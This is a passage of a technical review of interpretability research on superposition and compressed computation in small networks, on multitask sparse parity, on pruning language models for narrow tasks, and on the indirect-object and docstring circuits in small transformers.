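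The trained network had a lower loss than that, and each of its neurons took part in several functions, which looked like superposition. Braun and colleagues were unsure that it was, because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should. They called it "compressed computation" instead.

### Leakage in the residual stream

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random matrix. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite perpendicular. Two of them typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, so writing the inputs into the stream and reading them back leaks a little of each input into every other output. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling some of this leakage. In effect, the model is a plain one-layer network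 with no residual stream, trained on

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E W_E^\top$$

where $W_E$ is the random matrix, with one row per input, and $M$ mixes the other inputs into each target.

When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. They also took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean targets. Its loss went straight back to the naive level, which suggests that mixing does more than help training find a solution that would work without it. Random matrices gave much the same advantage as the original $M$. The advantage grew with the size of the matrix entries up to about 0.03, then shrank.

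With clean targets, sharing neurons can match the naive solution's error but can't reduce it. Suppose one input is active and positive. The network has no biases, so its outputs scale with the input, and its responses to the 100 inputs form a 100 × 100 matrix. Everything passes through 50 neurons, so this matrix has rank at most 50. The ideal matrix is the identity, and any matrix of rank at most 50 has a total squared error of at least 50 relative to it. The naive solution already achieves this minimum.

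With mixing, the ideal matrix is $I + M$, whose singular values spread out around 1. The network can reproduce the 50 largest and drop the 50 smallest, which now adds less than 50 to the error in total. But mixing also gives negative inputs nonzero targets, which adds error. For small $M$, the reduction in error grows in proportion to the entries and the added error grows with their square, which fits a loss that first falls and then rises.

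The trained weights also fit this account. The directions that the neurons read and write lie mostly in the space spanned by the top 50 eigenvectors of $M$. Bhagat and colleagues also built a network by hand from $M$ alone, using semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF), which approximates a matrix by a product of two smaller ones, one of which has no negative entries. They used the non-negative factor as the input weights because the trained input weights were mostly non-negative. The hand-built network's loss was lower than the naive loss over a range of sizes of $M$, and its loss curve had the same shape as the trained network's. But its loss never got as low, and its weights were less sparse, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars.

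The network trained with mixing responded to all 100 inputs about equally, at roughly 70% of the correct strength, and used a combination of neurons for each one. Someone who looked only at its weights and responses could reasonably have called this superposition.

It is less obvious why the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues did learn to share neurons under squared error. One difference is that those networks apply a ReLU to their outputs. Shi and colleagues describe a pattern in them where one neuron wrongly excites an output and another pushes that output below zero, so the final ReLU removes the error. The compressed computation model has no output ReLU, and the rank limit applies in full.

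### Training on the fourth power of the error

Under squared error, a hundred errors of 0.1 add up to 1, the same as a single error of 1. If the loss uses the fourth power instead, the hundred small errors add up to only 0.01, while the single error still counts as 1. This loss, called $L^4$, therefore favours many small errors over a few large ones, and the naive solution makes a large error whenever an ignored input is positive.

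Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this loss in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. (Heimersheim also co-wrote the two earlier papers, so the dispute is largely researchers revising their own result.) They removed the residual connection, which removes $M$, and trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs, each active 2% of the time. The network again learned the naive solution under squared error, but it learned all 100 functions about equally well under $L^4$.

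The measure of evenness was the standard deviation of the error across inputs, divided by the mean error. If half the inputs have no error and the rest have equal errors, this ratio is 1. It was 0.999 under squared error and 0.031 under $L^4$. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also gave values below 0.05, so the low ratio isn't specific to the fourth power.

The weights of the $L^4$ network form a code. Each input connects to 5 to 7 neurons, its codeword, with weights of about 0.34, and to all the others with weights of about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is roughly the best linear way to undo them. To check that codewords identify inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations from one input onto another input's codeword. In every pair with codewords of equal length, the strongest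 output switched to the one for the second input.

The outputs are too small, at about 81% of the correct value, because shrinking them also shrinks the leakage into other outputs. From this figure, and treating the output weights as an exact pseudoinverse, one can estimate the errors when a single input equals 1:

| | Naive solution | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the input's own output | 0 for half the inputs, 1 for the rest | 0.19 |
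| Typical error in each of the other 99 outputs | 0 | 0.08 |
| Sum of squared errors, averaged over inputs | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Sum of fourth powers, averaged over inputs | 0.50 | 0.006 to 0.014 |

The range in the last entry depends on how unequal the leaks are. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the naive solution had about 28 times the trained network's $L^4$ loss on the actual training distribution.

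By squared error, the shared code is worse than ignoring half the inputs. The rank limit still applies, but the code splits the error into pieces small enough that a fourth-power loss barely penalizes them. Whether this counts as computing 100 functions depends on how the outputs are used. If a later step rounds off small values, the shared code is far more useful because it signals every active input. But if that step sums many outputs, the leaks could add up to more than the signal.

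### How much the particular code matters

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then replaced the trained weights with a simpler version that had only three numbers to fit. They kept the list of neurons in each codeword but used one value for all weights inside codewords, another for all weights outside them, and a third to scale a pseudoinverse decoder. The loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network.

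Codes designed without looking at the trained network did about as well. Assigning five random neurons to each input gave 1.90 times the trained loss, and also making every neuron serve the same number of inputs gave 1.67. Swapping connections to reduce overlap between codewords lowered these figures to 1.36 and 1.12. The earlier network also limited overlap, by allowing two circuits to share at most one position. The trained network's choice of which neurons serve which input therefore seems mostly arbitrary. The variation among the weights inside codewords remains unexplained, though about two-thirds of it comes from smaller weights on neurons that serve more inputs.

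*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* repeats the comparison at widths from 50 to 400 neurons, mostly with twice as many inputs as neurons. It uses a demanding test of how many inputs can be on at once. To pass, a linear threshold on the weighted sums that feed the neurons must reliably show, for every input, whether it is on. Codes trained under squared error failed as soon as two inputs were on. $L^4$ codes passed with up to four inputs on at 50 neurons and up to ten at 400.

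Untrained random weights passed with three and eight. Training improved on chance, but the ratio between the underlying scores fell from 1.42 at 50 neurons to 1.18 at 400. All widths had the same number of training steps, so the largest networks may have needed more. Still, much of what makes these codes readable comes from having many random directions, which any network has before training starts.

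### Binary codes under a language-model loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim credit Gibson's *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026) with an earlier example of a trained network that computes in superposition. Gibson gave a one-layer ReLU network a random set of tokens with random strengths, and trained it to give equal probability to every token in the set and none to the rest of a large vocabulary. The loss was the KL divergence from the target probabilities. For fixed targets, this differs only by a constant from cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models.

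This network also learned a binary code and behaved like a Bloom filter, a data structure for recording which items are in a set. A Bloom filter assigns each item a few positions in a row of bits. Adding an item turns its positions on, and an item counts as present if all its positions are on. The filter never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes counts an absent item as present because other items have turned on all its positions.

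In the network, each token has its own set of neurons, and its output score depends on how much of that set is on. The neurons flatten their inputs, so a neuron turned on by three tokens counts about the same as a neuron turned on by one. The network output most sets of tokens almost perfectly. It made the same kind of error as a Bloom filter, in rare cases giving one extra token about the same probability as the correct ones. Gibson's account doesn't explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal, and Gibson notes that there is no evidence that large language models do this.

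### A dense circuit for every pair of inputs

Training does not always produce sparse codes. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, a task from Hänni and colleagues. Each network had 100 inputs, with exactly three on at a time, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. A second layer of weights computed the answers from the neurons' activations. Because most pairs have neither input on, the loss gave equal total weight to pairs with neither, one or both inputs on.

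Every neuron in the trained networks was connected to every input, unlike the sparsely connected neurons in the theoretical construction. Each neuron used two weights, typically 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no discernible pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to their weights. The table shows what each group outputs when the bias is 0.05 and no other inputs interfere.

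| Group's weights for the two inputs | Neither on | Only first on | Only second on | Both on | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 |
| First positive, second negative | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| First negative, second positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −4 |
| Both negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum after multiplying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The readout multiplies each group's output by the number in the last column and adds the results. The bottom row shows that this gives the AND of the two inputs. A third active input adds noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. Other combinations of the same four groups give other logical functions, such as XOR. The network spread each AND across many neurons even when it had 4,950 of them, enough to give each pair of inputs its own.

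Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is of order $s^2/d$ for the dense circuit, with $s$ active inputs and $d$ neurons, and $s/(\sqrt{d}\,\log^2 m)$ for the sparse one, with $m$ inputs. The dense circuit should therefore have the lower variance when $s$ is small compared with $\sqrt{d}/\log^2 m$. In the experiment, that ratio is about 1.5 and $s$ was 3, so the formula doesn't explain the result unless the omitted constants favour the dense circuit. The theory's rule would also connect each input to about 67% of the neurons at these sizes, so the circuit wouldn't be very sparse. The experiment shows that training produces a dense circuit in a small network, but it doesn't test the sizes for which the sparse construction was designed.

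Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Newgas used in training, also favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Random weights account for much of the result, as they do with the $L^4$ codes. Freezing the first layer at random values produced a similar readout, with a loss worse by only a constant factor.

### From one layer to language models

These experiments show that gradient descent can pack more functions into a layer than the layer has neurons. Having too few neurons is not enough to cause this packing, since whether the same 50 neurons computed functions jointly depended on the loss.

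Cross-entropy seems more likely than squared error to encourage sharing. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 but 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Small leaks into the scores of unlikely tokens barely increase the loss as long as those scores stay low. Gibson's network fits this expectation. But cross-entropy applies only to a language model's final output. A neuron in a middle layer has no target of its own, and how much its errors matter depends on what the later layers do with them, so neither the squared-error result nor the $L^4$ result applies directly.

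A larger gap is that all of these networks have a single layer of ReLU neurons, so they avoid the noise that builds up from layer to layer in the hand-built network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether training would still find a shared code in a deeper network, and whether anything like error-correcting layers would appear. Their main network also packs only two functions per neuron, and its inputs are independent random numbers, so it has no related skills that could reuse parts of each other's circuits.

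If language models contain circuits like these, ablation would affect the two kinds very differently. In the $L^4$ network, deleting one input's codeword would also take a neuron from as many as 54 of the other 99 inputs, each of which would lose about a fifth of its codeword. A researcher could still see which input was affected most. In the AND network, every neuron contributes to all 4,950 outputs, and the separate computations differ only in how those neurons are read. No set of neurons belongs to one pair, so a search for a sparse circuit would fail.

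## Networks trained on many parity tasks at once

Parity tasks are well suited to studying how varied training data affects a network, because an experimenter can train the same network on one task or on a mixture, and can choose which tasks depend on one another. The networks in the last section couldn't show this effect because they computed one kind of function on independent random inputs.

### Skills in order of frequency

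Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced multitask sparse parity in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to illustrate a theory of how networks learn many skills. The theory tries to reconcile two observations. The average loss of a language model falls smoothly, as a power law, when the model or its training set grows, yet particular abilities can appear abruptly. The proposed explanation is that what a network learns comes in indivisible units called quanta, such as a fact or a small algorithm. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. The share of samples on which the $k$th quantum helps follows a power law:

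$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose every missing quantum adds the same loss to the samples that need it. The avoidable loss of a network that has learned the first $n$ quanta is then proportional to the total frequency of the rest, which scales roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$. The network learns each quantum abruptly, but its average loss falls smoothly over many quanta. At $\alpha = 0.4$, halving the avoidable loss takes 5.7 times as many quanta. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 across different sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. At that exponent, halving the avoidable loss takes about 4,200 times as many.

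The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In multitask sparse parity, the input is a string of control bits followed by a string of task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines which subtask the network must solve. Each subtask has its own fixed subset of the task bits, and the label is the parity of that subset. For example, if the control bits are 010 and the task bits are 11001010, the second control bit is on, so the network must solve subtask 2. If the subset for subtask 2 is positions 2 and 7, both relevant bits are 1, so the label is 0. The network receives only the bits and the label, so it has to learn which positions belong to which subtask.

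Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on 500 such subtasks, each using 3 of 100 task bits. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Only one subtask is active at a time, which is the sparsest possible case, so sharing neurons should do the least harm here. The theory is about which skills a network has learned, and a skill can be discrete in this sense without having any neurons to itself.

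The evidence from language models is weaker. On most tokens, the loss of the Pythia models falls at several model sizes instead of in a single jump, so most predictions would have to draw on several quanta. To look for quanta directly, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients in the smallest Pythia model. A token's gradient indicates how training on it would change the weights. Many groups involved a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 predicted by the theory, but the method's uncertainty was at least 0.2. They thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete.

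Even on multitask sparse parity, the quantization model's predicted exponents are only approximate. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) repeated the task with various optimiser settings. With the best-performing settings, the measured exponents tended to fall between the quantization model's prediction and that of a "domino" model, in which some skills begin to improve only once others are fully learned.

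### A task that networks learn only as part of a mixture

In the quantization model, quanta are independent, but many real skills build on simpler ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) added this dependence in *On the creation of narrow AI*, a paper on when it is possible to make a small model that is good at only one thing. In their version, compositional multitask sparse parity, no two subtasks share a task bit, and several control bits can be on at once. The label is the parity of all the task bits belonging to the subtasks whose control bits are on. A sample is atomic if one control bit is on and composite if several are.

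For example, suppose there are three subtasks, numbered from 0, and the nine task bits are 101100111.

| Control bits | Task | Positions used | Bits there | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | {0} | 1, 5, 6 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 010 | {1} | 2, 3, 9 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 001 | {2} | 4, 7, 8 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 111 | {0,1,2} | all nine | six ones, three zeros | 0 |

The composite label is also the parity of the three atomic labels, which are 1, 0 and 1. A network that can already solve the atomic subtasks therefore needs to combine only three values instead of the nine raw bits.

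The main experiment had four subtasks, each using 4 of 64 task bits, so the composite task {0,1,2,3} was the parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, with different random seeds, on equal parts of the four atomic subtasks and the composite. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, usually within 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion samples. A fifth of the mixture was composite, so the networks trained on the composite task alone saw at least five times as many examples of it as the 27 networks had seen when they learned it.

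Parity over many bits is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits can still do no better than guess the label, so training gets almost no signal until the network has found all 16. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. These counts give only a rough sense of the difference in difficulty, because gradient descent doesn't try subsets one at a time. Atomic samples let the network find each group of four bits separately, and the networks did learn the atomic subtasks first.

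Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the atomic parities and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the composite task much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often (27 runs against 19). Extra parameters don't seem to be the reason, since single-layer networks widened from 128 to 361 neurons, with about as many parameters as the two-layer networks, succeeded in only 16 runs.

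However, a network with a single hidden layer did far better on the mixture than the networks trained on the composite alone, even though it has no second layer in which to combine the parities. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than combining them. The network may learn from the atomic samples which 16 of the 64 bits to use, which would help even if it then computed the composite from scratch.

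Varied data is usually thought to create overlap by giving the network more circuits to learn than it has separate neurons for. Here it also helps the network learn the circuit for the composite task, by teaching it the parts that circuit needs. If the composite task does reuse the atomic parities, removing one of them should break the composite too, however precisely a researcher removes it. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that real tasks may not show such strong effects. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad corpus of text.

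### Keeping one composite task and losing another

Michaud and colleagues next tested whether pruning, which permanently deletes neurons, could remove one skill from a broad network while keeping another. They trained networks with two hidden layers on eight tasks: six subtasks of three bits each and two composites, {0,1,2} and {3,4,5}, whose task bits did not overlap. They then tried to keep {0,1,2} and remove {3,4,5}.

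They gave each neuron an ablation score:

$$s_g = \left|\,\bar{L}(\theta_{-g}) - \bar{L}(\theta)\,\right|$$

Here $\theta$ is all the network's parameters, and $\bar{L}(\theta)$ is its average loss on the task to keep. The group $g$ contains one neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and $\theta_{-g}$ is the parameters after ablating that group. The score is the size of the change in average loss when the neuron is ablated. The researchers estimated it on 2,000 samples of {0,1,2} and deleted neurons in order from the lowest score to the highest. If each composite had its own neurons, those that served only {3,4,5} would score close to zero and be deleted first.

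Accuracy on {0,1,2} fell quickly, but another 1,000 steps of training on that task could restore it, even in more heavily pruned networks. A network can't learn a composite task from scratch in so few steps without atomic samples, so part of the original mechanism must have survived the pruning.

Michaud and colleagues pruned each network as far as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on the composite task {0,1,2}. In many of these networks, further training could still bring back some of the performance on the other composite, {3,4,5}. A network that fails a task after pruning can therefore retain much of what it needs to perform it. Some neurons also scored highly on most of the subtasks, including subtasks from both families, which is further evidence of entanglement.

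The random seed strongly affected how entangled the tasks were. In some networks, pruning for {0,1,2} removed {3,4,5} so thoroughly that retraining couldn't restore it. Networks with the same number of neurons and the same training data could end up either separated or entangled, which counts against a simple lack of neurons as the explanation. Training didn't reward separation, so the outcome depended on the starting weights. Similarly, in the small networks of Lecomte and colleagues, random starting weights left several features on one neuron.

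The two composites could also share a circuit, even though they have no bits in common. A network could set each atomic parity to zero when its control bit is off, then use one circuit to take the parity of all six results. Both composites would need that final circuit, so pruning for one would preserve it for the other. The shared circuit alone can't explain why {3,4,5} recovers so quickly, because that would probably also require traces of the parities of subtasks 3, 4 and 5, which {0,1,2} doesn't need. Patching second-layer activations from one composite into the other could help locate the shared step.

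The pruning method may also exaggerate the entanglement. It scores neurons one at a time, so if two neurons can substitute for each other, it scores both as dispensable. It also deletes whole neurons, but the tasks might separate more cleanly along other directions. Michaud and colleagues call their greedy strategy quite simple and say a more sophisticated one might do better.

Otherwise similar networks that differ in entanglement are useful for studying unlearning, the attempt to remove some of a model's knowledge without harming the rest. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) holds the data and the unlearning algorithm fixed and varies how much the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep overlap inside the model. More overlap led to more collateral damage. However, varying the overlap required changing how the models were trained, which may have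 changed other properties too.

### A penalty on whole neurons

To make the networks easier to prune, Michaud and colleagues trained them further on {0,1,2}, adding a group lasso penalty to the loss:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g \in G} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}, \qquad \text{minimise } \ \bar{L}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

The inner sum runs over one neuron's weights and the outer sum over all the neurons, so the penalty is the total length of the neurons' weight vectors. This favours using a few neurons heavily over using many slightly. Two weights of 1 add $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, to the penalty if they belong to the same neuron, but 2 if they belong to different ones. The group lasso also pushes just as hard on a weight vector of length 0.01 as on one of length 1, so a neuron that does nothing for {0,1,2} shrinks to zero. An ordinary penalty on squared weights pushes less as a neuron's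 weights shrink, so it tends to leave small nonzero weights.

After 10,000 steps with $\lambda = 0.001$, the connections were visibly sparser. Michaud and colleagues recomputed the scores and pruned again. They could now delete more neurons before performance on {0,1,2} dropped, and they could not recover performance on {3,4,5} at any level of pruning.

The penalty separated the tasks by destroying one of them. Because {3,4,5} no longer contributed to the loss, the penalty did not sort the two composites into different neurons of a network that still performed both. (Training with very few connections from the start is an attempt to separate the circuits while keeping many tasks.) The long training on one task may also have caused some of the forgetting on its own. Still, the result shows that a network can keep {0,1,2} without keeping enough of {3,4,5} to recover it, so the tasks do not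 require the entanglement left by ordinary training.

### Random pruning in Llama

Michaud and colleagues then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model from Meta, with Python code as the narrow task. They removed neurons from its MLP blocks and, in some runs, whole dimensions of the residual stream along with every weight that reads from or writes to them. Ablating each unit separately would have taken too long, so they used an estimate called the attribution score:

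$$\hat{s}_g = \left|\,\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i\, \frac{\partial \bar{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\,\right|$$

$\bar{L}$ is now the average loss on Python. The formula multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which estimates the effect of deletion by treating the loss as linear. A single gradient calculation gives scores for every unit. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates correlated with true ablation scores at 0.80 for neurons, but only 0.05 for residual stream dimensions.

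Deleting neurons quickly raised the loss on Python, and a moderate amount of further training on Python brought it back down. Group lasso training made the model easier to prune but slightly raised its loss, and pruning first and then retraining was more efficient overall.

Michaud and colleagues also deleted units at random for comparison. At first, the randomly pruned model did worse than the one pruned by attribution, but the gap closed during recovery. With half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream dimensions removed, the model pruned by attribution took 5,365 steps to return to the original loss of about 1.3 nats. By then the randomly pruned model was at 1.301 nats. The researchers conclude that the features relevant to Python do not seem to be in a separate set of neurons, at least not one that attribution can find.

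Equal performance after retraining is weak evidence for this, because retraining can hide large differences between pruning methods. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compares several rules for choosing which weights to delete. Their results differ widely immediately after pruning, but with some retraining the differences disappear as models get larger. The better rules had partly been making up for the lack of retraining.

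However, pruning and retraining reached a given loss with much less data than training a small model from scratch, or than distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, so recovery is more than learning Python again. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, made a similar comparison on general web text, using models with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B. They removed half the parameters by narrowing the layers and retrained on 50 billion tokens. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 66.3%, against 59.9% for a model of the same shape trained from random weights on the same tokens. A model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens, the total used for the pruned model and its parent, reached 67.5%, so enough training can replace what a pruned model inherits.

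The scores before recovery are more informative. At that stage, choosing neurons by attribution did better than choosing at random, so neurons do differ in how much they matter for Python. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) likewise finds that choosing neurons by their activations preserves more performance than choosing at random, in every task-specific model and at every level of pruning it tries. But a neuron that matters for Python may matter just as much for other kinds of text. The Llama experiment doesn't measure this, because Michaud and colleagues evaluated their pruned models only on Python, which they list as a limitation.

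Python is also broad for a task treated as narrow. Predicting it takes English for the comments, some arithmetic, and the ability to copy variable names from earlier in the file. Even a model with separate circuits for each skill might need most of them to predict Python, and reuse would then explain the absence of Python-specific neurons just as well as compression does.

There is evidence that narrower abilities are more localised. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the attention heads that matter most for a particular task. Across six models, including an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the top five heads sharply reduced performance on that task but left performance on general language benchmarks mostly intact. This finding is compatible with the pruning result because the ablation removes heads rather than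 neurons and involves no retraining.

### Many circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end by asking where the generality of large models comes from. If it comes from a large and diverse set of circuits, each specific to a task, one could in principle transfer the relevant circuits into a small model and get a specialist as good as the original. But if a model's abilities come from a single unified algorithm, there may be no separate circuits to extract, and a narrow model as strong as the general one could be hard to make.

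Some circuit comparisons published in 2026 suggest that circuits are specialised. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) extracts a circuit for each of several language and arithmetic tasks and finds that the two groups are largely separate. The separation held even when the language task was to parse sentences about as structurally complex as the arithmetic expressions, although a general-purpose parser would have been useful for both. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds divisions within single tasks, as a circuit found on one variant of a task often fails to account for the model's behaviour on another.

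Different circuits can implement the same algorithm. Makou and colleagues, for example, found interchangeable routes to the same computation. How much circuits overlap also depends on the size of the units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks overlap even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks. The same model could therefore look unified or specialised, depending on which units a researcher examined.

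Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, varied the training data instead. Their parity tasks form trees. The root task is to compute the parity of a few bits. Each child task takes its parent's answer and the parity of a few more bits, and returns 0 only if both are 1. The network is never given the tree or the intermediate answers, so it can either build on the parent's circuit or compute the child's answer directly from the bits.

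In one experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a private parity with a parity that all of them shared. On the task that Minniti and colleagues single out, the loss dropped to about half a bit, stayed there for a while, and then fell close to zero. One would expect a loss of half a bit from a network that had learned only the private parity, because the answer is always 1 when that parity is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when it is 1. The second drop came when the network learned the shared parity.

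They then changed only how often child tasks appeared relative to their parents. When the two were almost equally common (a ratio of 1.1), networks learned the parents first, as one would expect if the children build on them. When children were five times as common, networks learned most of the children first, and their loss curves were consistent with learning each task by a direct shortcut. In their theory, a network acquires a computation sooner if more examples need it, which favours frequent child tasks, and if what it already knows makes the computation easier to learn, which favours children whose parents it has already learned. The 16-bit composite task was too hard to learn directly, which would explain why the networks needed the atomic subtasks there.

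This evidence comes from the order of learning and the shape of loss curves, over three random seeds. Minniti and colleagues didn't ablate the parents' circuits to see whether the children failed, and a network that learns a child task before its parent could still develop shared parts for both later. They also haven't tested the theory on natural language or large language models. If it applies to them, a language model could contain general machinery for some skills and separate shortcuts for others, depending partly on how often each skill and its simpler components appeared in training.

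## Indirect objects and Python docstrings: circuits found on narrow prompts

In the parity experiments, control bits specified which task the network had to solve, so the experimenters could tell the tasks apart. Ordinary text has no such labels. To study one behaviour in a trained language model, researchers have to write prompts that elicit it and look for the components that matter on those prompts. The same components may have other functions on other text, which experiments on those prompts alone won't reveal.

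### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for this kind of search in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studies how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

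For comparison, Wang and colleagues wrote the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated and no answer was correct. Patching in activations from these sentences removes the information about which name repeats but keeps the grammar. They then worked backwards, looking first for heads that directly changed the scores of the two names, then for heads that changed what those heads attended to, and so on.

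An earlier head can change where a later one attends by changing the later head's query. At each position, a head forms a query and compares it with a key at every earlier position. The better the match, the more the head attends to that position and the more information it copies from there.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. In the example sentence, they work as follows:

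| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went", after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" onto the next word |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and supply much the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads | Last word | Read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
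| Name mover heads | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Last word | Take over if the name movers stop working |

Together, the heads find the repeated name, rule it out and output the other one. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

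After seeing A followed by B, an induction head normally helps predict B when A appears again, which here would mean predicting "went" after the second "John". In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John".

### Backup heads and missing parts

To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues removed all the known ones at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like ordinary name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the subject.

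They suggest that dropout may explain the backup heads. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to work even when parts are missing. They also point out that heads are more likely to look redundant when researchers study only a small part of what a model learned. Two heads may do the same thing with names in these sentences but different things elsewhere, in which case neither is just a backup for the other.

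Backups make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel, either one alone will reproduce its behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. The intact circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference, and the two stayed close when the researchers removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original logit difference, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism. The study also left the MLP blocks alone, although the model can't do the task without those after the first layer.

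### Head 1.4 in the docstring circuit

Another project studied how a much smaller model completes Python docstrings. The model had four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks, and was trained on ordinary text and Python code. A docstring is a description inside a Python function that often lists the function's arguments in order. Suppose the definition lists `load, size, files, last` and the docstring already has lines for `load` and `size`. After the next `:param`, the model should predict `files`. It did so about 75% of the time.

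The model could get this right by finding `size` in the definition and taking the name after it, by counting lines and taking the third argument, or by ruling out the names already in the docstring and choosing the earliest one left. The researchers were fairly sure that it used at least the first two methods to some degree. To isolate the first method, they added extra names to the definition so that counting or elimination would give the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing. The "docstring circuit" is therefore the circuit for one of several methods, and the prompts determined which one.

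Call the three relevant names A, B and C. They appear in that order in the definition, the docstring has lines for A and B, and the model must produce C. The researchers changed one part of the prompt at a time and patched the heads individually:

1. Changing C in the definition pointed to heads 3.0 and 3.6, which copy C to the output. (The number before the dot is the layer, counting from 0.)
2. Changing A and B in the definition pointed to heads 1.4 and 2.0. Head 1.4 copies information about B onto the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from there onto C. The position of C now carries a record that B came before it.
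3. Changing A and B in the docstring pointed to head 1.4 again, this time at the last `param`. There it attends to B, the word that followed the previous `param`, and copies it forward.

Heads 3.0 and 3.6 can then match the two copies of B and find C.

A researcher who ran only the second experiment would call head 1.4 a previous token head, or a "fuzzy" one, because it spreads its attention over the last few tokens. A researcher who ran only the third would call it an induction head. Each label would fit all the evidence from its own experiment. The head would go unnoticed in the first experiment, because nothing it passes on depends on C.

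The researchers compared the two roles directly using prompts of the form X A B C X, with the same token at both ends. A pure induction head would attend from the last token to A, while a pure previous token head would attend from it to C.

| Token X | Where head 1.4 attends | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| `param`, or a new line with six spaces | Mostly A | Induction |
| Comma | Itself and the last few tokens | Fuzzy previous token |
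| `=` | The same, but less to itself | Fuzzy previous token |
| Most ordinary words, such as "lemon" | The marker that opens the text | Inactive |

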